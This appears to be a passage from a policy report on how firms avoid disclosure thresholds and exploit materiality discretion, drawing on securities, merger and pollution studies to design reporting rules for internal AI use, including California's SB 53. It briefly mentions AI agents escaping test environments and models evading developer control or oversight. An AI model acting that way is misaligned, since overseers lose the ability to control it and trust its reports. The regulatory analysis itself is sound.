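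Even then, the rule would cover only things that go wrong. When Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview in February, nobody broke in and nothing failed. The same is true when a lab deliberately lets a new model edit training code. DORA comes closest to covering such cases with its category of "significant cyber threats", which need not have caused any harm. But firms report those threats voluntarily, and a threat qualifies only if it has a high probability of materialising, which would exclude a small chance of a catastrophe.

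## How firms stay below numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold gives every firm just above it a reason to get below it. Under the EU's financial rules, for example, a bank whose critical system fails has a strong incentive to restore it, or to record it as restored, just before the two-hour threshold. Economists have measured how firms stay below thresholds for company size, mergers and pollution. None of their studies concerns AI, but some examine disclosure rules, and an AI lab could use the same methods to avoid disclosure.

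### Measuring the pile-up

The usual evidence of avoidance is bunching, an unusually large number of firms just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose a law requires a report from every company with annual sales of $10 million or more. A researcher counts the companies in each $1 million band of sales, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from $10 million, and extends it across the bands near $10 million. The extended curve estimates how many companies would be in those bands without the law.

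| Annual sales | Companies the curve predicts | Companies observed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8–9 million | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| $9–10 million | 105 | 145 | +40 |
| $10–11 million | 100 | 66 | −34 |
| $11–12 million | 95 | 89 | −6 |
| $12–13 million | 90 | 90 | 0 |

There are 40 more companies than expected just below the $10 million sales threshold and 40 fewer above it. This suggests that 40 companies kept their sales, or their reported sales, below the threshold to avoid the reporting requirement.

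The number of extra companies just below the line also gives a rough idea of how far they moved. If every company near the line had moved, the 40 missing from above it would otherwise have sold between $10 million and $10.4 million, so none would have given up more than $400,000 of sales. In real data, companies respond less uniformly. In the table, 66 companies stayed between $10 million and $11 million while six moved down from above $11 million, presumably because some companies find it easier to move than others.

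The method assumes that the curve would be smooth without the law, and that the law doesn't affect companies far from the threshold. Researchers can test the first assumption by looking for a pile-up in years before the law took effect, or at values that no law uses as a threshold.

### Company size and the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rules

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to vouch for those controls. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor requirement for companies with a *public float* below $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers or very large shareholders.

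Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected the floats that companies reported from 1993 to 2015. There was no detectable bunching at $75 million up to 2002. From 2003 on, the curve predicted 1,121 observations (each one company in one year) between $66 million and $75 million, but there were 151 more, an excess of about 13 percent. The curve predicts roughly 125 observations per $1 million of float in this range, so the excess suggests that companies lowered their float by up to about $1.2 million.

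The effect is real but modest. Nearly all the bunching took place from 2003 to 2009. It virtually disappeared from 2010 to 2015, even though the exemption was permanent by then and firms had, if anything, more reason to keep it.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied how companies stayed below the threshold. They compared 806 exempt companies with 485 that were already subject to the rule and had a market value below $150 million, and checked whether the gap between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the law existed. According to a 2008 draft by Gao and colleagues, the exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of their financial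 year. The SEC measures float on the last business day of that quarter, so a share price that dips for a few weeks around that date can keep a company exempt for a year.

In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found significant bunching at three float thresholds for lighter disclosure or audit duties: $25 million (from 1992), $75 million (from 2002) and $700 million (from 2012, for companies that had recently gone public). In a 2022 draft, they report no bunching at these values in years when the rules were not in force, and none at three placebo values. A general preference for round numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the bunching.

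The two teams disagree about what the companies did. In the later study, Ewens and colleagues compared companies just above and just below each threshold, in years with and without the rule. Those just below it had more debt, paid out more to shareholders and released more bad news in the second quarter, though not in the third. But they had not cut investment by any detectable amount, and insiders held no larger share of the stock. The disagreement matters because cancelling a factory harms people, while replacing some equity with debt does little harm to anyone. The later study looks more closely at companies near the threshold, where the incentive is strongest, so its conclusion that companies mostly adjusted their finances seems more plausible. Still, companies may have cut investment without the study detecting it.

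Researchers also disagree about how costly the rules are. Ewens and colleagues reason that, for a company that finds escaping the rule only just worthwhile, the cost of carrying too much debt equals the cost of complying. Using an existing estimate of what excess debt costs, they put compliance at 1.2 to 1.8 percent of market value for companies near the thresholds, or $1.2 million to $1.8 million for a company worth $100 million. Dharmapala is more cautious. A small pile-up of companies below a threshold may mean that compliance is cheap, or that compliance and lowering the float are both expensive, and nobody can observe the cost of lowering the float directly. Dharmapala thinks claims of very heavy burdens look doubtful.

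Michael Ewens told Columbia Business School that companies are unlikely to manage their float indefinitely, because they aim to grow and will eventually cross the threshold. Once a company's float crosses $75 million, the company keeps the heavier duties until its float falls below a lower exit level, which the SEC set at $50 million in December 2005 and raised to $60 million in 2020. A threshold for internal AI systems could work the same way, so that a lab couldn't end its reporting duty by trimming a system to just below the threshold.

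Whether bunching left anyone worse off depends on what the rule would have achieved at the companies that escaped it. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that just one of the costs of misreported internal controls came to $719 million. Those figures cover exempt companies in general, most of which were already small and did nothing to stay exempt.

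### Mergers too small to report

Before 1976, competitors in the United States often merged quietly, hoping the two businesses would be too integrated to separate by the time the authorities found out. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act ended most of this by requiring companies to notify the antitrust agencies before large mergers. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, the minimum size for notification rose from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, which immediately exempted many deals.

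Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change as a natural experiment. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to the reduced scrutiny. A search for bunching just below the threshold could have missed this response, because firms can take advantage of an exemption by making more exempt deals, without shrinking any deal to qualify.

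Stapp (2019) objects in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that more mergers do not by themselves prove less competition. Some of the extra deals may have been harmless ones that the cost of notification had discouraged.

Later work on kidney dialysis partly answers this. Patients need treatment near home, so a deal that is tiny by national standards can leave a town with one provider. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, dialysis mergers that were exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and lowered quality, while the agencies policed the reported ones effectively. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought about $2 billion in benefits for $10 million in costs. Dialysis is only one industry, and probably among the worst cases, but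 it shows how a threshold can fail when a deal's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

Other firms adjust the deal itself. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the notification thresholds. These deals tended to involve private companies, whose value is easier to dispute because they have no market price. Their contracts also left more room to assign a low value. With a threshold of $50 million, for instance, a buyer willing to pay $54 million might pay $48 million up front and promise the rest only if sales reach a set level, or offer it to the acquired company's managers as future pay.

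After such deals, product prices rose, as did the share prices and profit margins of the buyers and their competitors. The competitors' gains suggest that the deals weakened competition, because a merger that only made the buyer more efficient should have hurt its competitors.

In *Stealth Mergers*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024) found that research spending also fell and markets became more concentrated after unreported mergers in which the parties probably had not manipulated the price. A regulator that caught every artificially low price would therefore still miss harmful deals whose true price was below the threshold.

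### Pollution on days without monitoring

Under the US Clean Air Act, an area whose air fails the national standard must adopt a plan to clean it up, which can mean costly controls on local industry. Many of the government's air monitors don't run every day, and some run only every third or sixth day, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published online.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality on monitored days, which came one day in six, with the five days in between. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on average when the monitors were off. The gap was more than 7 percent in counties whose recent pollution was close to the legal standard, but almost zero in the same counties after a period of good air. When an agency permanently closed a monitor, the six-day pattern near it disappeared. Cities also issued more air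 quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have contributed to the gap.

This pattern is hard to explain innocently, because weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, let alone one that strengthens when a county is at risk of failing a test.

Newer data support the general finding, though less clearly. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered 1,187 monitoring sites from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9 percent higher on days without monitoring at sites with a three-day schedule, and about 4 percent higher when daily monitors were off. The result was inconclusive for the six-day schedule, which Zou studied. The inspectors' pollution estimates relied partly on the monitors' own readings, which are missing for the days when the monitors were off, so some of the gap may be an artefact.

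The inspectors found significantly worse air on off-schedule days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites, but at only 22 of 609 daily ones. Some sites had cleaner air when the monitor was off. The inspectors did not claim to have caught anyone cheating. They recommended that the EPA stop circulating the schedule widely and regularly compare monitor readings with other pollution data, and the agency agreed.

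A daily air monitor is scheduled to run every day, so a gap in its data raises the suspicion that its operators switch it off when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a statistical test for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. In its own preliminary screening in 2022, the EPA found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors and 36 of 1,536 ozone monitors were off more often on high-pollution days. Those shares are small, and a few monitors would show this pattern by chance.

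As with public float, the people under the rule know the measurement schedule in advance and need to be below the threshold only then. An AI rule that counted the agents with access to training code on the last day of each quarter would give a lab a reason to withdraw that access for the day. An average over the whole quarter, or a check on a date the lab can't predict, would be much harder to prepare for.

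Firms can also stay below a threshold by underreporting, without changing their activity. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the releases that US plants reported to a public register of toxic chemicals with readings from government air monitors. Where plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. They also tested whether the digits in the reported figures followed the pattern usual in genuine data, and the results cast doubt on the reports for lead and nitric acid. Neither method proves much about any single plant, and a monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby. Showing that a particular report is false requires measuring the same quantity at the same site.

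### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and also tested a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has good reason to please the client. Audits typically cost about 24,000 rupees ($480), well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

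Two industrial regions had 473 plants that had to submit audits. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of these plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays, and how much | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
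| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeat a random 20 percent of them unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants in the existing system. Auditors in that system had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent were just under it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The engineers found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

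The repeat visits showed that the auditors had made up many of the numbers. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Without the second set of measurements, the pile-up could have meant that plants had really cleaned up just enough to comply, since going further costs money.

The new system reduced such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop. Some false reporting remained. Auditors in the new system placed 39 percent of plants in the narrow band for airborne particles, while the engineers found 14 percent there.

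About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers think those readings were genuine.

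The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the way the regulator punished violations explains why. The regulator imposed its most severe penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to the level at which punishment became likely, which was far above the legal limit.

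The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every plant in the new system got it at the same time. There are good reasons to think that each part depends on the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of a repeat visit could collect the fee and still accept a bribe. One who faced repeat visits but depended on plants for work would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

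The researchers tentatively estimate the package's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. One gap was that about 30 percent of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been especially likely to skip it.

Two years is also a short test, since plants and their new auditors might learn to collude over time. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) describes something similar in China, where an outside firm runs each city's air monitors and the choice of firm is unrelated to the city's characteristics. Some cities gave their assigned firm other contracts, and pollution dropped visibly around the time of signing. Assigning monitors fairly is therefore not enough to prevent collusion if the two sides can do business afterwards.

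Outside assessments of AI labs, such as METR's, depend on the companies' goodwill. The Gujarat experiment suggests that evaluators will be more candid if someone other than the lab assigns the work, pays for it and has another team repeat part of it. With so few labs and qualified evaluators, random yearly assignment may be impractical. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and an evaluator of internal AI systems surely would.

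### Three routes under the line

Firms in these studies stayed below a threshold by changing the activity, by restructuring or splitting it, or by misreporting the measured amount. These methods need different remedies.

| Route | What firms and officials did | Effect on the underlying risk | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the activity | Polluted less on monitored days; did more mergers of a size that needed no notice | Lower in the first case, but only while someone was measuring; higher in the second | Measure continuously or unpredictably; choose a measure that tracks harm |
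| Restructure or split it | Replaced equity with debt; moved part of a merger price into later payments | Little or no reduction | Count related parts together |
| Misstate the measure | Invented pollution readings; counted more shares as insiders' holdings | None | Have someone independent repeat the measurement |

The example about insiders' holdings comes from a 2016 study by Feng Gao, which Dharmapala summarises. Among 716 companies, those likely to face the highest audit costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered the float they reported. This did not necessarily involve lying, because the float depends on the definition of an insider, which leaves some room for judgement.

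Lawmakers sometimes want firms to change their activity to stay below a threshold. If a rule requires a report whenever an AI agent can edit training code without human review, and a lab adds human review to avoid the report, the lab has become safer. If the lab instead divides one agent's permissions among three that work together, safety has not improved. A threshold therefore works better when it measures something a lab can lower only by lowering the risk, a condition that training compute meets loosely at best.

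Regulators will also find avoidance harder to detect among frontier AI developers than researchers did in these studies. Dharmapala's analysis used about 10,000 observations to find an excess of 151. There are only a handful of frontier developers, which is too few to fit a curve to, and one that falls just below a threshold may well be there by coincidence.

A regulator could look for bunching within a single lab, however, if the lab had to log every change to its internal systems, including those too small to report. Suppose a rule required a report for any upgrade that raised a test score by 5 percent or more. If the log listed 30 upgrades between 4 and 5 percent and two between 5 and 6 percent, the regulator would have reason to ask the lab for an explanation. The lab might have a good one, since engineers often prefer to make changes in small steps. But the regulator would know which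 upgrades to ask about, and could have someone independent rerun the tests.

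## How firms use discretion over what is material

When a law requires firms to disclose anything "material", they have no numerical threshold to stay below, so researchers can't look for bunching just under one. Instead, they look for signs that firms misjudge importance in their own favour: hiding a serious cyberattack, calling a large error immaterial, filing bad news when few people are watching, or describing a risk too vaguely to inform anyone. This evidence is harder to interpret than bunching, because people can reasonably disagree about what is material.

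### Why silence should give a firm away

In theory, firms should gain little from silence. Suppose four companies are worth $100, $90, $80 and $70 a share. Investors know these four values but not which company has which, and no company can lie. If all four stay silent, investors price each at the average, $85. The two best companies then gain by proving what they are worth. That leaves two silent companies worth $75 on average, so the $80 company proves its value too. Only the $70 company stays silent, and investors can infer what it is worth.

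Disclosure costs can stop this process early. If proving its value costs a company $10 a share, through lawsuits or secrets revealed to competitors, the $100 company still gains by disclosing, since it keeps $90. The other three companies are worth $80 on average, which is all the $90 company would keep after disclosing, so it has no reason to disclose. Weak enforcement also stops the process. If nobody punishes lies, the $70 company can claim to be worth $100, and investors stop believing any company's claims.

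The argument also assumes that investors know the company has something to reveal. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, use a 1985 model by Ronald Dye to show what happens when they don't. If a company says nothing, investors lower its share price by the average loss from a hidden attack, multiplied by the chance that it is hiding one. The company therefore discloses an attack only when the resulting loss would be smaller than that discount. If losses are spread evenly between zero and 10 percent of the share price, the model gives these results:

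| Chance, in investors' view, that a silent company is hiding an attack | Largest loss the company will disclose | Average loss from the attacks it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 10% | It hides none |

So the company discloses mild attacks and hides severe ones, the opposite of what a materiality rule requires. Outsiders who hear nothing from an AI lab likewise can't tell whether it found no problem, didn't look, or found one and kept quiet.

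### Hiding the worst cyberattacks

Amir and colleagues tested this prediction on 276 cyberattacks against 156 listed US companies from 2010 to 2015. They counted an attack as disclosed if the company announced it before or when an outsider discovered it, and as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days but said nothing before an outsider discovered it. In the remaining 86 cases, the company called the attack immaterial or ignored reports of it.

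| | Attacks | Average share price change over three days | Over a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then discovered by an outsider | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |

The monthly figures also suggest that managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40 percent chance that it has happened. This estimate assumes that disclosed losses are spread evenly from zero up to the largest loss a company will disclose. That largest loss is then twice the average, or 1.44 percent, which is 40 percent of the 3.56 percent loss from withheld attacks.

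Share prices may fall further after a withheld attack partly because investors are punishing the concealment, but the withheld attacks were also worse by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type of data and number of records stolen. The sample leaves out every withheld attack that nobody discovered, which is a harder problem. If severe attacks are easier to discover, the sample overstates how bad withheld attacks typically are. The study is good evidence that companies hid some serious attacks, but its 40 percent figure is only a rough estimate.

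Companies that didn't disclose a cyber-attack most often said it was immaterial. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that the real reason was probably fear of lawsuits, which almost always follow disclosure.

### Calling accounting errors immaterial

A company that finds a material error in its past accounts must issue a *restatement* and announce it on Form 8-K. If it judges the error immaterial, it can make a *revision*, which corrects the old figures in a later report without a separate announcement. Revisions rose from about 35 percent of all corrections in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020, according to the SEC's *Assessing Materiality* (2022).

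In *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021) studied corrections that managers had deemed immaterial. The sample covered 3,559 corrections between October 2008 and December 2015, according to Eller College of Management's *New Research from the Eller College Shows Immaterial Errors Point to Control* (2021). Immaterial corrections rose from 4 percent to more than 10 percent over that period, while material ones fell from 3.2 to 1.5 percent. This could be good news, since one would expect the same trend if companies were catching small problems before they became large.

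Share prices fell modestly after companies corrected small errors, and those companies were more likely to have further errors, weak internal controls and critical letters from the SEC. An AI regulator could likewise learn from a lab's log of minor incidents.

Other evidence suggests that some companies used revisions to avoid restatements. In *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Rachel Thompson reports that 45 percent of the revisions in her sample met at least one criterion for materiality, such as exceeding 5 percent of net income or hiding a missed earnings forecast. Meeting one criterion doesn't prove that an error was material, since under Bulletin 99 companies are supposed to weigh all the circumstances. Still, investors seem to have thought these errors mattered. Share prices fell about as much over the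 following month as they did after restatements, after accounting for the criteria each error met.

Thompson then compared companies with and without a clawback policy, which lets a company recover managers' pay after a restatement. Companies with clawbacks reported 70.1 percent of their apparently material errors as revisions, against 26.8 percent for the others. Companies that adopt clawbacks may differ in other ways, but the link was stronger where managers had more to lose from a clawback and where the error met fewer of the criteria, which made its materiality easier to dispute. Clawbacks were meant to discourage bad accounting, but they also gave managers a reason to call errors immaterial. The SEC partly addressed this in 2022 with a rule that requires listed companies' clawback policies to cover revisions too.

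The SEC's accounting staff also described several arguments they had heard from companies and found unpersuasive. Some companies argued that investors ignore whole parts of the accounts, so errors there could never matter. Others argued that an error was immaterial because other companies had made it too, or because a second error cancelled it out. If its competitors gave agents access to training code, an AI lab could easily argue that doing the same was immaterial.

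### Burying bad news

A company that must disclose bad news may still be able to choose when. The best-known evidence comes from *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, in which DellaVigna and Pollet found that 60 percent of the share price response to a Friday earnings announcement was delayed, compared with 40 percent on other weekdays. They concluded that weekends distract investors.

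A later paper, *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016), disputes this explanation. It separates companies that had ever made a Friday announcement from those that had not. The Friday companies got weaker reactions from Monday to Thursday as well. Among these companies, the reaction on Fridays was no different from other days, so the apparent Friday effect came from the kind of company that announces on Fridays.

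deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, measured attention directly, using more than 120,000 announcements. Announcements after the market closed got 7 percent fewer news articles and 19 percent fewer downloads from the SEC's website. On the busiest reporting days the drops were 12 and 30 percent. Attention was no lower on Fridays, yet companies still released worse news then as well as after hours and on busy days. Managers may simply be wrong about Fridays. Alternatively, the suspicious cases may be concentrated in the evening, as Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, found. Companies released their worst earnings news on Friday evenings, were less likely to hold a conference call afterwards, and had insiders who traded in the direction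 of the news.

Companies schedule earnings announcements in advance, but most other Form 8-K reports follow unexpected events, so they are more like reports of AI incidents. *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?* covers non-earnings reports from 2005 to 2013 and finds that companies filed bad news after trading hours more often. This timing apparently didn't help them, because share prices reacted just as strongly as they did to bad news filed at other times.

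Companies may be able to distract investors from bad news by announcing something else at the same time. *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study by Rawson, Twedt and Watkins of 49,652 Form 8-K filings for which the company also issued a press release on the same day. A third of the press releases were about a different event. Companies filing bad news were 7 percent more likely than others to issue unrelated good news with it. When they issued an unrelated release, fewer people downloaded the filing and the share price took longer to adjust.

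Similar evidence exists for data breaches, where state deadlines of 30 to 90 days give companies plenty of time to choose a date. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) examines whether companies announced breaches between 2008 and 2018 on days they could have predicted would be busy with news, such as those when many other companies report results. When predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, companies announced 4.44 percent more breaches. The shift was small overall but larger for severe breaches and those with internal causes. The potential gain was large, since the median loss in market value was $347 million on an average news day and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier. TUM's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022) includes the researchers' recommendation to give companies as little choice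 over timing as possible.

A regulator that has to read every report is harder to distract than an investor, so these tactics should matter less for confidential reports about internal AI. The tactics could still weaken the effect of the public summaries.

### Warnings that say very little

The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 percent of the S&P 500 flagged AI as a material risk, up from 12 percent in 2023. Many of the warnings are general. Fortune (2025) reported that about one in five S&P 500 companies named AI-related threats to cybersecurity, but 40 cited only cybersecurity in general.

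The most detailed evidence on disclosure quality comes from *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), which used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. It counted a warning as substantive only if the warning explained how the risk arises and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, 41.2 percent of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 percent did so substantively. Pure boilerplate was fairly rare, but most of these reports named an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining how harm could happen or what the company was doing about it.

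The model classified passages in seven of the 9,821 reports as describing actual harm from AI, but when the researchers checked them by hand, only four reports did. Few companies may have had a material incident to describe, and annual reports are a poor place to look for one. The quality ratings are approximate because one person labelled all the passages used to check the model.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, found that the share of US companies mentioning AI risk in their annual reports rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. They also read the 2024 AI risk warnings of 50 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The large technology companies tended to attribute harm to misuse by others rather than to their own development of AI. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. The omission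 may have been legal, because the reports only have to cover risks that are material to investors.

Companies have reasons to be vague, since a specific warning can help a competitor or a plaintiff. But under US law, risk warnings can protect a company from fraud claims over its forward-looking statements only if they are specific rather than boilerplate, according to The Pomerantz Monitor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The studies suggest that this incentive has not been strong enough to stop companies from writing vague warnings about AI.

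Since 2019, the SEC has not required companies to ask permission before redacting terms from the contracts they file, provided that the terms are immaterial and the company treats them as confidential. The company decides whether a term meets these conditions, though SEC staff can ask for the full text. A redacted passage may contain a legitimate secret rather than bad news.

### What makes discretion harder to abuse

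Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an undisclosed cyberattack when state law clearly required them to report it than when the threshold left more to their discretion. The study measured insider trading rather than disclosure, but the result suggests that discretion over reporting makes it easier for managers to exploit what they know.

A clear duty can also specify which facts a company must give. In Jaworski and Sutton's data, 64.5 percent of the reports that mentioned an AI supplier did so substantively, a far higher share than for AI risk. The share is high partly because naming a supplier was enough to count as substantive. But it also illustrates why specific questions work, since a lab asked to name every system that can edit training code will find it harder to answer vaguely than one asked to describe its "material risks". Broad guidance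 has a weaker record. Companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance on it, but researchers disagree about whether the quality improved, according to the review by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

The chance of being found out also affects whether companies disclose. In the 2018 study of cyberattacks, companies that disclosed had more analysts following them, stronger governance and fewer serious weaknesses in their financial controls. They were also more likely to be in high-tech industries, the study's rough measure of lawsuit risk. These are correlations, but they fit Dye's model, in which a company reveals more when investors are more suspicious. Protecting whistleblowers should encourage disclosure for the same reason, because a lab that expects a leak has less to gain from silence. People familiar with the matter exposed Meta's 2026 breach of another company,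 for example.

British companies under stricter oversight mention AI risk more often. On London's Main Market, 57.8 percent of 2025 reports mentioned it, compared with 6.4 percent on AIM, a London market with lighter rules. AIM companies must still describe their principal risks, but the UK Corporate Governance Code doesn't apply to them. They are also smaller and mention AI less in general, so the rules probably explain only part of the gap.

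Penalties that depend on a company's own label can backfire, as the clawback evidence suggests. If an AI law fined labs only for incidents they classified as "significant", it would reward them for classifying significant incidents as minor. The law would do better to penalise hiding or misclassifying an incident than reporting one.

### The incentive not to look

A firm can also avoid disclosing a problem by not looking for it. A lab might expect a review of its agents' logs to cost $1 million and save $4 million by preventing later trouble, for a net gain of $3 million. A duty to report serious incidents can turn that gain into a loss. If the review has a 10 percent chance of finding such an incident, and reporting it would cost $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, the duty adds an expected cost of $5 million. The lab is then $2 million better off skipping the review, as long as nobody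 else would find the incident.

Direct evidence of how firms use this discretion is scarce because a firm that doesn't look has no record of what it missed. Research on auditors comes closest. Before an audit, the auditor sets a numerical limit for materiality, which determines how precise the work has to be. Investors don't normally see these limits, but auditors report them to their US regulator. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, uses that data to compare each limit with the normal range for a company of that kind. Auditors with looser limits worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections.

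Companies whose auditors set the loosest limits also had a later restatement rate nearly 6 percentage points higher, in a sample where the overall rate was 3 percent, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Accounting Professor Interviewed on Materiality and Financial Reporting* (2019). This suggests that the smaller corrections reflected less thorough checking rather than cleaner accounts. It shows that a high threshold can reduce how much is found, but not that a duty to disclose makes firms look less, because the auditors had chosen the limit themselves.

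AI labs have a similar choice about how hard to look. A reporting duty would have made Anthropic's search of its own test runs in July 2026 riskier for the company. A law could counter this by requiring labs to search. For example, it could require them to review a random sample of agent logs each month and report how many runs they checked, even if they found nothing. Labs could still search carelessly, so outside reviewers would need to recheck some of the same logs, as in the Gujarat experiment.

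## State laws on internal use in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws that require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's law was in force when AI agents got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. The New York and Illinois laws copy most of California's definitions and therefore have most of the same gaps.

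### Whom SB 53 covers and which risks count

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies its internal-use duties only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train the most powerful model in the world and use it internally, and it would have to report only certain incidents until it released the model.

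A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That work includes developing, storing and using the model, so a model that never leaves the company can pose such a risk. The model must also do one of these things:

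- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets a numerical threshold for the harm but requires only that its probability be "material". Under the Supreme Court's test in *Basic*, a large harm can make up for a low probability, and the reverse. SB 53 allows much less of this. Suppose one internal system has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one that kills 60. The expected number of deaths is 2 for the first and 0.06 for the second. Yet only the second can pose a catastrophic risk under the law, and only if a 0.1 percent chance is "material".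 Because the harm must come from a single incident, many smaller harms with the same cause can't be combined to reach the threshold, though they would be under the EU's cyber rules.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish any "material modification" to their safety frameworks within 30 days. It prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law defines neither phrase. It also doesn't specify to whom a fact must matter, so a court might choose the public or the state's emergency agency instead of securities law's reasonable investor.

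### What "extensively" leaves open

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they approach ten subjects, and to comply with it. One subject is reviewing risk assessments and safeguards as part of a decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law does not directly order developers to review safeguards before staff start using a new model. The framework must also cover securing unreleased model weights and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) connects that last provision to growing concern about AI systems that evade the controls meant to govern them.

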